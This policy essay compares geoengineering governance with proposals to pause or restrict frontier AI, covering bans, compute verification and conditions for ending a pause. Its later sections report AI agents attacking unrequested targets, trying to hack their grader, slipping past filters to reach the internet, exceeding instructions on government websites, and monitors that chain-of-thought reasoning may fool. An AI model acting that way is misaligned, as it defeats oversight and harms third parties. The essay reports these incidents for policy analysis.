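They argue first that research cannot solve the worst problems. A field experiment cannot show who should control the planet's temperature, or what would happen to a country harmed by the result. UNEP concedes that small experiments cannot settle how the whole climate would respond. They are right about these limits, but research can still remove a political problem by showing that a method does not work. Ocean iron fertilisation lost most of its supporters this way, without any agreement on who would control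 it.

The two sides also read the precautionary principle differently. UNEP wrote that "precaution does not mean paralysis". The other side replies that precaution limits dangerous activities and cannot justify them, and that the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions rather than to try a second intervention in the climate. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues cite three recent advisory opinions from international courts. They rely most on one from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. On their reading, developers must show that the technology is safe and governable before going further.

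The advisory opinions concern states' general obligations on climate change, and they do not bind states as a judgment would. Reversing the burden of proof while banning outdoor experiments would also require developers to produce evidence that the ban stops anyone from collecting. Supporters of non-use can accept this, since they think the technology would be ungovernable even if the particles were harmless. But then their case depends on that political judgment, and the burden of proof adds little to it.

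The last complaint in the reply, about consent, is also its best point. UNEP recommends "inclusive" participation, but a government can consult people without giving them the power to refuse. The Saami Council took the same position in practice. ARIA's Arctic project met the standard of consent because the communities could have said no, but no procedure yet exists that would let everyone affected by a deployment refuse it.

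### Supervised research

Supporters of supervision mostly started from voluntary principles. In 2009, a group of British academics led by Steve Rayner wrote the Oxford Principles. They wanted geoengineering regulated as a public good, with public participation in decisions, open publication of results, independent assessment of effects, and rules before any deployment. A committee of the British Parliament endorsed the principles in 2010, and the American Geophysical Union, a society of earth scientists, published a similar ethical framework in 2024.

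Disclosure is the easiest part for governments to make compulsory. A 1971 US law already requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it to the federal government. Such a rule does not prohibit any activity, but it would have prevented some of the trouble at Alameda, where residents learned of the spraying from a newspaper.

In February 2023 more than sixty scientists, including the former NASA climatologist James Hansen, published an open letter supporting research on reflecting sunlight. They wanted small field experiments as well as modelling, and stated that supporting research did not mean supporting use. A second letter that year, *A Call for Balance*, answered the non-use campaign more directly and defended international assessment of the technology. The letters showed that academics were divided, which made it harder for the non-use initiative to present its view as the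 scientific consensus.

The usual objection to supervised research is that supervision makes the technology seem normal. Once there are committees, codes of conduct and public engagement plans, officials may start to treat geoengineering as one more policy to manage and stop asking whether anyone should develop it. Supporters reply that secret or private work would go ahead without supervision and teach the public less. Whether the objection holds depends on how often supervisors refuse projects. If a committee has never refused one, it is hard to tell whether it is supervising the research or promoting it. ARIA's committee can at least recommend against funding a project.

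Supervised research can also be combined with a ban on use. In December 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment in the European Union together with responsible research on the risks. This combination is probably the most defensible of the geoengineering options for someone who takes the slippery slope argument seriously but doubts that it is decisive. A ban gives up almost nothing while nobody wants to use the technology, and researchers working under supervision could still find that it should not be used.

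### Bans in American states

US states have passed the strictest laws on geoengineering. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances into the air for the "express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. In Florida a violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Unlike the CBD decision, these laws do not exempt small experiments.

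Many supporters of the bans believed in "chemtrails", the false theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals secretly sprayed on the population. The trails are mostly ice crystals formed from water vapour in the engine exhaust. Legislators therefore believed they were stopping something already under way, or said so to voters who believed it. Other supporters had more ordinary reasons, such as objecting to weather modification without the consent of the people below.

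The state bans passed easily because no local company was selling cooling and few if any researchers planned to test it there. They are therefore poor evidence that legislators will restrict a profitable technology. They also show that a ban can be popular for reasons unconnected with the best arguments for it, which causes problems later. A legislature that banned geoengineering to stop chemtrails has no obvious way to tell when the ban has achieved its purpose, and good research on real risks is unlikely to change its mind. Some voters who want to restrict AI may also be worried about jobs, electricity bills or deepfakes. They can help to pass a law on dangerous models, but they may be dissatisfied if it covers nothing else.

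### Amodei's three steps

Amodei now thinks that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, this could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. His plan to gain this time begins with the embedded evaluators whom Karpf distrusts. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and asked governments to require it of its competitors. This is supervised research, with closer supervision than any geoengineering team has had, since ARIA's committee reviews plans but does not work in the laboratory.

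The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to how fast they advance. Amodei notes that some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

He does not insist on this order, and the steps do not all depend on each other. That is an advantage over the talks in Nairobi, where one group of countries could stop everything. If talks with China failed, evaluators could still work inside American companies. The disadvantage is that the easy step may be the only one anyone takes. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but unless a competitor or a government also agrees to a limit, the company may have little reason to listen.

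### The White House Accord

The American government chose a looser form of supervision. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A week later he and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the title does not refer specifically to the superintelligence that some people want to ban. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

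The accord contains no limit on how capable a model may become or how quickly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Like the Oxford Principles, the accord relies on people keeping their word. But the Oxford group wrote its principles when nobody had anything to deploy, while the six companies were already running the business they promised to control.

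According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord's commitments into binding regulation. The accord would then have served as a draft that the companies had already accepted. But if the White House decided against regulation, officials could cite the accord as a reason to oppose any proposed law.

### The Sanders-Casar bill and calls for prohibition

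Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Violators could in some cases face up to 20 years in prison.

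In geoengineering terms, the bill combines a non-use agreement for superintelligence with a moratorium on the most advanced development, followed by supervised research. This combination is sensible because the permanent ban applies only to the systems that worry people most. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

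The definition of superintelligence could cause problems. Cappelletti reports that the term covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Software has long exceeded human ability at chess, so regulators would have to decide which abilities count and how many a system must exceed. The second part of the definition describes the danger well, but nobody can safely run a full test for it. A developer facing prison would probably stop far short of the threshold. Supporters may want that margin, but the ban would then also prevent research on systems that were not superintelligent.

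Outside Congress, the October 2025 statement set conditions for lifting its prohibition on superintelligence, whereas the bill's ban has no end. Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, by the president of the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to require licences before both development and release, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. It responded to a week of speeches at the United Nations, during which Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that people must keep control of AI. Like the CBD decision, the declaration states an aim that few would oppose, and it falls far short of a halt that companies would have to obey.

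### Which objections apply to AI

| AI proposal | Nearest geoengineering instrument | Standing in early December 2026 | Main objection that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Supervised research | Voluntary | Makes risky work look acceptable |
| White House Accord | Voluntary principles | Signed by six companies | Makes risky work look acceptable |
| Coordination among democracies | London Protocol amendment | Proposed | Governments may not ratify it |
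| Sanders-Casar pause | Moratorium | Bill in Congress | Hard to pass |
| Ban on superintelligence | Non-use agreement | Petition and bill | May stop other research |

The objection that a moratorium is impossible to negotiate applies fully to a worldwide AI pause, but much less to a national law. Governments could not agree on a report about geoengineering, even though hardly any of them wanted to use it, and the country with the leading AI companies has rejected international governance outright. Congress could pass the Sanders-Casar pause without other countries' agreement, though it would then have to deal with competitors abroad.

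Getting the necessary governments to act should be easier in AI. The London Protocol depended on dozens of governments that had no particular interest in the ocean experiments, whereas only a few countries have companies at the AI frontier, and all of them are paying attention. A treaty between the United States and China would cover most of the development that matters, so it could do more than a declaration by 22 other countries, though those two also have more to lose by agreeing.

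The objection that a non-use agreement bans research is stronger for superintelligence than for geoengineering. A climate scientist forbidden to spray particles can still model them, but an AI researcher can't simulate a superintelligent system without coming close to building one. A ban on superintelligence therefore also rules out the most direct way to study it. Researchers could still study weaker models, which Amodei considers very informative now that those models are capable enough to deceive, so a ban is easier to defend in 2026 than it would have been in 2023.

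It is too late to worry that supervision will make AI products seem normal, because people already use them at work and at school. The objection still applies to newer practices, especially letting models do most of the research on their successors. An auditor who certifies that a company manages this process well also accepts that it should continue. Requiring evaluators to state separately in every report whether the company should stop could reduce this problem.

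### Banning something nobody uses

Only a few researchers and investors would lose anything from a ban on solar geoengineering. AI is already in daily use, and OpenAI alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A law that switched off the AI products people use now would meet resistance from people who have never heard of an AI pause. If "restricting AI" meant switching off those products, the geoengineering record would be almost no help.

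Most of the proposals leave existing AI products alone. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal for a pause did so explicitly, and a ban on superintelligence forbids something nobody has. Users would lose possible improvements, some of them very large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But people seem to defend what they already have more readily than benefits that experts predict. Solar geoengineering might prevent trillions of dollars of climate damage a year, and that prospect has not overcome the opposition to it.

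Solar geoengineering is a poor guide to where a ban on AI should begin. Stratospheric cooling has no everyday use, so a ban on deployment does not interfere with any existing activity. Superintelligence would probably develop through a series of similar-looking upgrades to models that people already use. Customers would want each upgrade, and investors have already paid for them. Banning the final step would mean refusing an ordinary-looking product at some point before it.

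The treaties that Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues offer as models for a non-use agreement include better precedents for this. One is the ban on mining in Antarctica, where nobody was mining, but two others cover things that were in wide use. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments cut production on a timetable, poorer countries got extra time and money, and manufacturers found substitutes. The other treaty, signed in 1997, banned anti-personnel landmines, but armies that expected to be invaded had no equally good substitute. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries on Russia's borders have recently left.

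For ordinary users of AI, the model they already have is a good substitute for one that does not exist yet. An AI company that fears its rivals, or a government that fears another government, has no such substitute, because no existing model will make up for falling behind. Drafters can therefore expect users to accept a pause that spares current products and allows repairs to them. They should design most of the restriction around the few companies and governments that will not accept it.

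## Checking compliance and dealing with those who stay out

Those who reject a restriction can refuse to join it, or join and cheat. How much this harms everyone else depends on how soon they notice and what they can do about it. A solar geoengineering programme big enough to change the climate would be hard to hide, but a small release can easily go unnoticed.

### Seeing a geoengineering programme from outside

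Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider a programme that lowers global temperatures by 1°C by the middle of the century. It would need to keep a hundred or more specialised aircraft flying. If each flight carried 20 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, releasing a million tonnes a year would take 50,000 flights, or roughly 137 a day. A million tonnes is about a fifteenth of what Mount Pinatubo released. By the rough conversion used earlier for Parson and Keith's thresholds, releasing that much each year would offset less than a tenth of the extra heating from carbon dioxide.

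Satellites and balloon-borne instruments would also detect the particles. They already track what volcanoes put into the stratosphere, and a haze that kept thickening without an eruption would need another explanation. The effect on the climate would take the longest to detect. Reaching Parson and Keith's upper threshold of about 50,000 tonnes a year would take 2,500 flights, and anyone watching the airfields would notice them years before climate scientists could measure the effect.

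Preparations are harder to identify, because a government can develop a high-altitude aircraft for other reasons. In one of four scenarios set in 2036 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether the accusation is true. The centre's *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) recommends independent monitoring on the grounds that governments need it whether they want to use the technology or prevent its use.

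### Make Sunsets and Mexico

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of Make Sunsets, launched two balloons from Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking the Mexican government. The government found out only after the launches became public. In January 2023 it announced its ban on solar geoengineering experiments, objecting to the lack of notice and consent. The company later launched from Nevada.

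Mexico's response led Make Sunsets to move its launches across the border, where they continued. These launches had little physical effect, since the company would have to repeat its entire reported output about 150 million times to match the eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

Many small actors could in theory have the same effect as one large one. Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, explored whether private groups might cool the planet with large numbers of small balloons. But if each balloon carried a kilogram, releasing a million tonnes a year would take a billion launches, too many to go unnoticed. A regulator can reasonably deal with the smallest releases by requiring people to report them and fining those who don't. This requirement would mainly protect consent, the lack of which was Mexico's complaint.

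### Who could afford to carry on

*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) count ten states that could meet the technical requirements for solar geoengineering. They think only the United States and China have the much broader power needed to continue against strong opposition. The other eight could start, but outside pressure could probably stop them. According to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), only the largest economies could deploy even a fleet that cooled just the poles, moving between them with the summer.

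Countries could also pool their resources. *Addressing social science questions about solar radiation modification*, from Resources, describes modelling in which a small "club" of nations achieves an effective global deployment. Diplomats would then have to press several governments at once.

Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, object to the word "rogue" because it suggests the offender is an exception in an otherwise orderly system. They would start from rivalry between states. The United States has airstrips all over the world, China's investments in foreign transport may give it similar reach, and a British security think tank has suggested that Russia might use aerosols to disrupt other countries. A government that wanted to cause disruption would not need to cool the planet evenly, and could spray in only one hemisphere.

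This is a fair criticism of any estimate that assumes the sprayer wants a better climate. But Möller and Young also say that serious disruption would take a large deployment, so other governments would still see it. They might not be able to stop it if the country responsible is a great power. An international treaty from the 1970s forbids hostile environmental modification, but the United States insisted on weaker wording than the Soviet Union had proposed, and lawyers generally do not regard the treaty as an obstacle to solar geoengineering.

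### Negotiating under pressure

Young also led three two-day crisis simulations for the Centre for Future Generations' project. In all, 35 academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners played governments and other parties, each with its own aims and red lines. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that no group agreed on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection. Sovereignty and strategic competition drove the talks more than concern about the climate. The players often ignored the scientific representatives, especially early on, and countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves negotiated at a disadvantage.

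The organisers built today's tensions into the exercise, so the players' rivalry is not surprising. A role play with 35 people is also weak evidence about real governments, but its result agrees with the two failures at the United Nations Environment Assembly.

To protect their own experiments, players representing states exploited the lack of agreement on where research ends and deployment begins. This would be even easier in negotiations over AI, since a company can call its internal use of a new model "research". An agreement should define both terms before anyone has an experiment to defend.

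### The displacement argument

Supporters of open geoengineering research often argue that restricting it leaves the field to less accountable people. University scientists publish their results and depend on their reputations, so protests and funding rules stop them first, while a private company can carry on. On this view, the end of SCoPEx helped make it easier for ventures such as Stardust to go ahead.

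Stardust dates from 2023, and Make Sunsets launched its first balloons two years before SCoPEx ended in March 2024, so the end of SCoPEx can't have prompted either company to start, although Stardust announced its $60 million afterward, in October 2025. The cancelled Swedish flight of 2021 came before both companies and may have been the turning point, but Reynolds and Wagner were already writing about private balloon fleets in 2019.

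Open research also did not shrink as private ventures grew. ARIA's programme began after SCoPEx ended, and in February 2026 Chalmin, writing for a group that opposes the technology, reported in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that funding for high-altitude research was "increasing massively". Public and private funding may both have grown because the climate outlook worsened. Better evidence for displacement would be investors or scientists who joined a private venture because a university project had been refused, or more private ventures in countries with stricter rules on universities.

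Good evidence supports the weaker claim that restrictions on universities do not restrict companies. That is reason enough for drafters to cover private funding at least as strictly as public funding.

In AI, the displacement argument is mostly that careful companies would lose customers to careless ones. Harvard had no customers for Stardust to take, so the argument is stronger for AI than for geoengineering.

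### Looking inside an AI company

Outsiders can see a data centre and often estimate how much electricity it uses. But someone has to look inside to tell reliably whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one to answer requests (inference).

Embedded evaluators are the simplest way to check compliance, and Amodei's plan starts with them. McKay (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* that none of the plan's three steps would slow development much by itself. Evaluators could still confirm whether a company was keeping to a limit, provided they knew about all of its computing power.

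A company can cheat by doing forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, regards this as the main gap in almost any limit short of switching the chips off. If a company promised, as Anthropic has, to keep a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, evaluators could watch its main research cluster the whole time and miss the model being used in another building. Lifland therefore wants companies to report regularly how they divide up all their computing power, and outside auditors to check the reports.

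Dean and Larsen say this would require a company to log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person or customer responsible, the model and the data. Auditors would use the log to work out how much computing went into capabilities research. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. If that means 6 percent of all a company's computing power, a company with a 20 percent limit on capabilities research could use 26 percent without being detected.

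### Monitoring data centres

Auditing works for companies that agree to it. To cover everyone else, governments would need to know where the chips are. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets out a scheme in which governments would:

- prohibit training runs above a compute threshold;
- move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres;
- track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored sites receive them;
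- restrict research that would make the threshold useless, such as work on more efficient training;
- let other countries verify all of this.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The scheme builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes monitoring the largest sites first. It measures their size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Before the agreement took effect, governments would track domestic clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. On the first day, they would begin monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000, while inspectors and aircraft watched for anyone removing chips.

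Finding the chips is probably easier than checking what they do. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes two kinds of check. Inference-only verification would establish that the chips were running only permitted models. An inspector could, for example, repeat a random sample of the declared work and see whether the answers matched. Training verification would check that a training run stayed within agreed limits. It is harder, but it would allow some training to continue, so Lui does not want researchers to put all their effort into inference-only verification.

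A treaty to pause AI training now would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites to check compliance, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a non-specialist's survey by David (in Somerville). Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for inference, so that customers could keep the AI products they have.

### The hardwired pause

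Krueger and colleagues propose a "hardwired" pause, in which chip factories would switch to making inference-only chips. A thief or smuggler could not use these chips to develop a stronger model.

Inspectors would have less to check, because they would no longer need to work out what each new chip was doing. The proposal also takes advantage of how few factories can make advanced chips. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* even says there is really only one maker of the most advanced chips, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.

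Existing chips are the harder part, because they can still train models until someone replaces them. A government that wanted to cheat would have to hide a large number of them or make new ones in secret. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent.

Someone would also have to decide which models to approve and keep the approved list secure. Approved models could do research on better algorithms, a risk Barnett warns about for inference in general. Nobody could use those algorithms to train a new model on inference-only chips, but anyone with a hidden stock of older chips could.

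### What the last 0.1 percent could train

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. The world's total number of AI chips keeps rising, so the table uses three assumed totals, in H100-equivalents.

| Assumed world total | Chips not located (0.1%) | Operations they could perform in a year |
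|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 million | 30,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Even the smallest total leaves enough for a training run above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. Barnett says training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, the numbers in the top and bottom rows.

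This is the worst case, because it assumes one owner has all the missing chips and can use them together. Ten thousand people with one chip each would be much less of a threat. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw about 7 megawatts for the chips alone, as much as several thousand homes, so it would leave traces in electricity records. The figure of 0.1 percent missing is also an upper limit, since Krueger claims governments could find more than 99.9 percent of the chips.

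With a world total of 10 million chips, locating 99.9 percent would still leave 10,000 missing. To keep the missing chips below 10²⁵ operations a year, governments could lose track of only about 800, so they would have to locate 99.992 percent. And if the owners of a hidden cluster kept improving their algorithms at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year, 10,000 chips could do as much a year later as 60,000 could at the start. A treaty should therefore set targets for both the share of chips located and the largest cluster that could escape notice.

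### The surveillance objection

At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell inference and train narrow models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

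This is exaggerated as a description of the first years of a pause. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would visit industrial sites owned by large companies and have no need to examine anyone's laptop. Barnett also suggests that governments encourage small users to rent computing power over the internet, which would let them use AI chips without spreading the chips across many locations.

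Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become capable of training dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor them too. Developers are also learning to train one model across many distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) over ordinary internet connections between continents. Engineers could design chips that communicate slowly with chips outside an approved group, but nobody has worked out how slow these connections must be to prevent frontier training without hurting other scientific computing.

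Barnett's list of further measures shows where this could lead. Internet providers might look for suspicious data transfers, intelligence agencies might search for hidden training runs, and officials might regularly interview AI researchers about their work. Some of these measures would be seriously intrusive. Restricting research on efficient training would delay the need for them, but it would also be intrusive. A law could limit the problem by setting a minimum size for the clusters that inspectors may monitor and requiring a new vote to lower it.

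### The China objection

The other common objection is that China would keep developing AI in secret while American companies paused. Each side would have the same reason to cheat and the same difficulty proving that it had not, so the objection does not depend on China being especially dishonest. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

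Krueger replies that a hardwired pause would not depend on trusting China, since cheating would require hidden chips or a secret chip factory. This is convincing for new factories, which are enormous and extremely hard to build, but less so for chips already in military data centres. Barnett points out that governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into these centres, and may stockpile chips if they expect an agreement. American officials would have to open their own sites too.

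Enemies have agreed to intrusive inspections before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. An earlier negotiation shows what can be done when the two sides can't agree on inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the two countries' positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections a year to allow. That summer they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests.

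An AI agreement could likewise cover only the largest training runs at first. The drawback would be greater than in 1963, because the smaller runs left out could soon produce equally capable models.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss ways to check more, based on oversight, technical proof and the computing infrastructure itself, and say that all need further research and testing. The China objection is therefore strong against an American pause with no agreement behind it or a treaty that relied on promises, but weaker against a pause that began only when both countries could inspect each other's large data centres.

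A third country that refused to join would have less power to wreck the agreement if it had to buy its chips from members, because they could refuse to sell to it. Some researchers also propose chips that need a regular licence signal to keep working, which the supplier could withhold. In an extreme case, Barnett would support using military force against a dangerous project, which carries obvious risks.

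### What one defector costs

| Activity | What outsiders could notice | Cost if they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Small balloon release | Usually nothing, unless someone announces it | Almost no physical harm, but a loss of trust |
| Geoengineering deployment | Aircraft, frequent flights and particles | Changes in temperature and rainfall across the world |
| Large AI training run | Chip purchases, buildings and electricity use | A model that others cannot be sure is ever deleted |
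| Running a finished AI model | Very little | Anything from nothing to a catastrophe, depending on the model |

Solar geoengineering is easier to monitor than AI at harmful scales, because releasing more material increases both the harm and the evidence. Governments can monitor large AI data centres fairly well, but they lose track of models after training. Barnett notes that the biggest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train.

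A country that started spraying against other countries' wishes would harm them, but they would have time to respond. The particles fall out within a couple of years, and if the others forced an early stop, little masked warming would return. One secret training run could do more lasting damage to an AI agreement. The violator would have a stronger model, and the others would have given up their own progress without getting the safety they expected. Even if the violator offered to delete the model, nobody could verify that no copies remained. Inspectors would therefore have to find the run before it finished, which at frontier scale gives them months at most.

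## Deciding when a restriction ends

Governments that can enforce a restriction still have to decide when to lift it. Without a stated end condition, researchers cannot tell what they would have to achieve. A badly written condition may be impossible to meet, or so loose that a company can declare it met whenever it wants to resume development.

### Conditions that block their own evidence

The CBD moratorium is meant to last until, among other things, geoengineering has an adequate scientific basis. On the strict reading of its research exemption, scientists may not test anything outdoors, so they cannot collect some of the evidence needed to end the moratorium. AI Impacts describes much the same problem outside the treaty, where large countries want more research before they use aerosol injection, but opponents block that research.

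Models, laboratory work and volcanic eruptions still provide some evidence, and small outdoor experiments would provide more. But if "adequate" means knowing how the whole climate would respond to years of spraying, no research short of deployment can meet the condition. A restriction could avoid this problem by naming specific uncertainties, such as how calcium carbonate affects the ozone layer, and permitting the experiments that would reduce them.

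Opponents answer, as they did to UNEP, that experiments cannot settle the doubts about politics and consent. McKinnon adds in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that safe deployment would require states and private companies to trust one another for many decades, possibly centuries.

This is a good reason to write separate scientific and political conditions. The CBD decision has both, since its conditions also include an effective system of control. But a political condition can be circular too, because governments have little reason to build a control system for a technology that nobody is allowed to develop. Anyone who believes no political arrangement would ever be good enough should argue for a non-use agreement, because a moratorium implies that something could end it.

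### What the extra time is for

Amodei would ask of any AI pause, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, but he calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In the July break-in at the AI start-up Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Researchers could not have studied such behaviour in the models of 2023.

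If Amodei is right, an AI pause is less circular than the geoengineering moratorium, because researchers could keep studying the models they already have. It is less clear how far their findings would apply to stronger models. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases mention "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as an obstacle to making such cases as rigorous as those in aviation. It would therefore be more realistic to end a pause when researchers can show that the next modest increase in capability is safe than to wait until they can show that superintelligence would be.

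Amodei also wants time for public debate about how to use the technology. No technical result can show that the public has debated enough, so a legislature would have to set an end date for that part of the pause.

Other people want a halt with no planned end. On 30 September 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, and in November Hendrycks proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. The best reason for leaving the end open is that nobody knows how long alignment will take. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. If Amodei is wrong, an extra year or two may achieve little.

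That is a strong argument against a fixed end date, which companies could wait out, but a weaker one against a condition, which can take as long as necessary to meet. A pause with no condition for ending it also gives companies little reason to do alignment research. No result would let them resume, so they would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has stopped and restarted frontier training twice, which makes it the best available example of how such a decision works in practice.

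| | Pause announced in August | Pause of September to October |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that the Astra model had critical hacking abilities | An agent in training reached the internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Changes | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No internet access during frontier training, and other safeguards |
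| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI announced the earlier pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company resumed work in stages. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for more evidence of alignment. Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait for more secure computer systems, and safety research moved to those systems first.

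New monitoring software was to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it covered. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the monitors have a weakness because they partly rely on a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), which does not always reflect the model's real aims. Pachocki said OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

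About a month later, some of the new controls failed. On 20 September, an agent practising web searches on a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused the rest of the work on its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the wider pause came within hours of the company disclosing that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on federal government websites.

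OpenAI gave two versions of the end condition. In the more precise version, it would confirm it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It also said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outsider could check whether the gap was closed, but not whether the company was confident enough.

Training resumed on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks later the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. These may have been minor, and finding weaknesses is the evaluators' job, so the discovery does not prove that the restart was unsafe. But OpenAI might have learned of the vulnerabilities sooner if the condition had required an outside test before the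 restart.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the August pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Because OpenAI made both decisions itself, it could stop without waiting for a regulator. But the company later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which gave it an incentive to judge itself ready to restart. A sensible rule would let a company stop whenever it liked but require someone else's approval to restart after a serious incident.

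### Termination shock

In geoengineering, the main fear about stopping is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if large-scale deployment of solar geoengineering ended suddenly, for example because of war, sabotage or a natural disaster.

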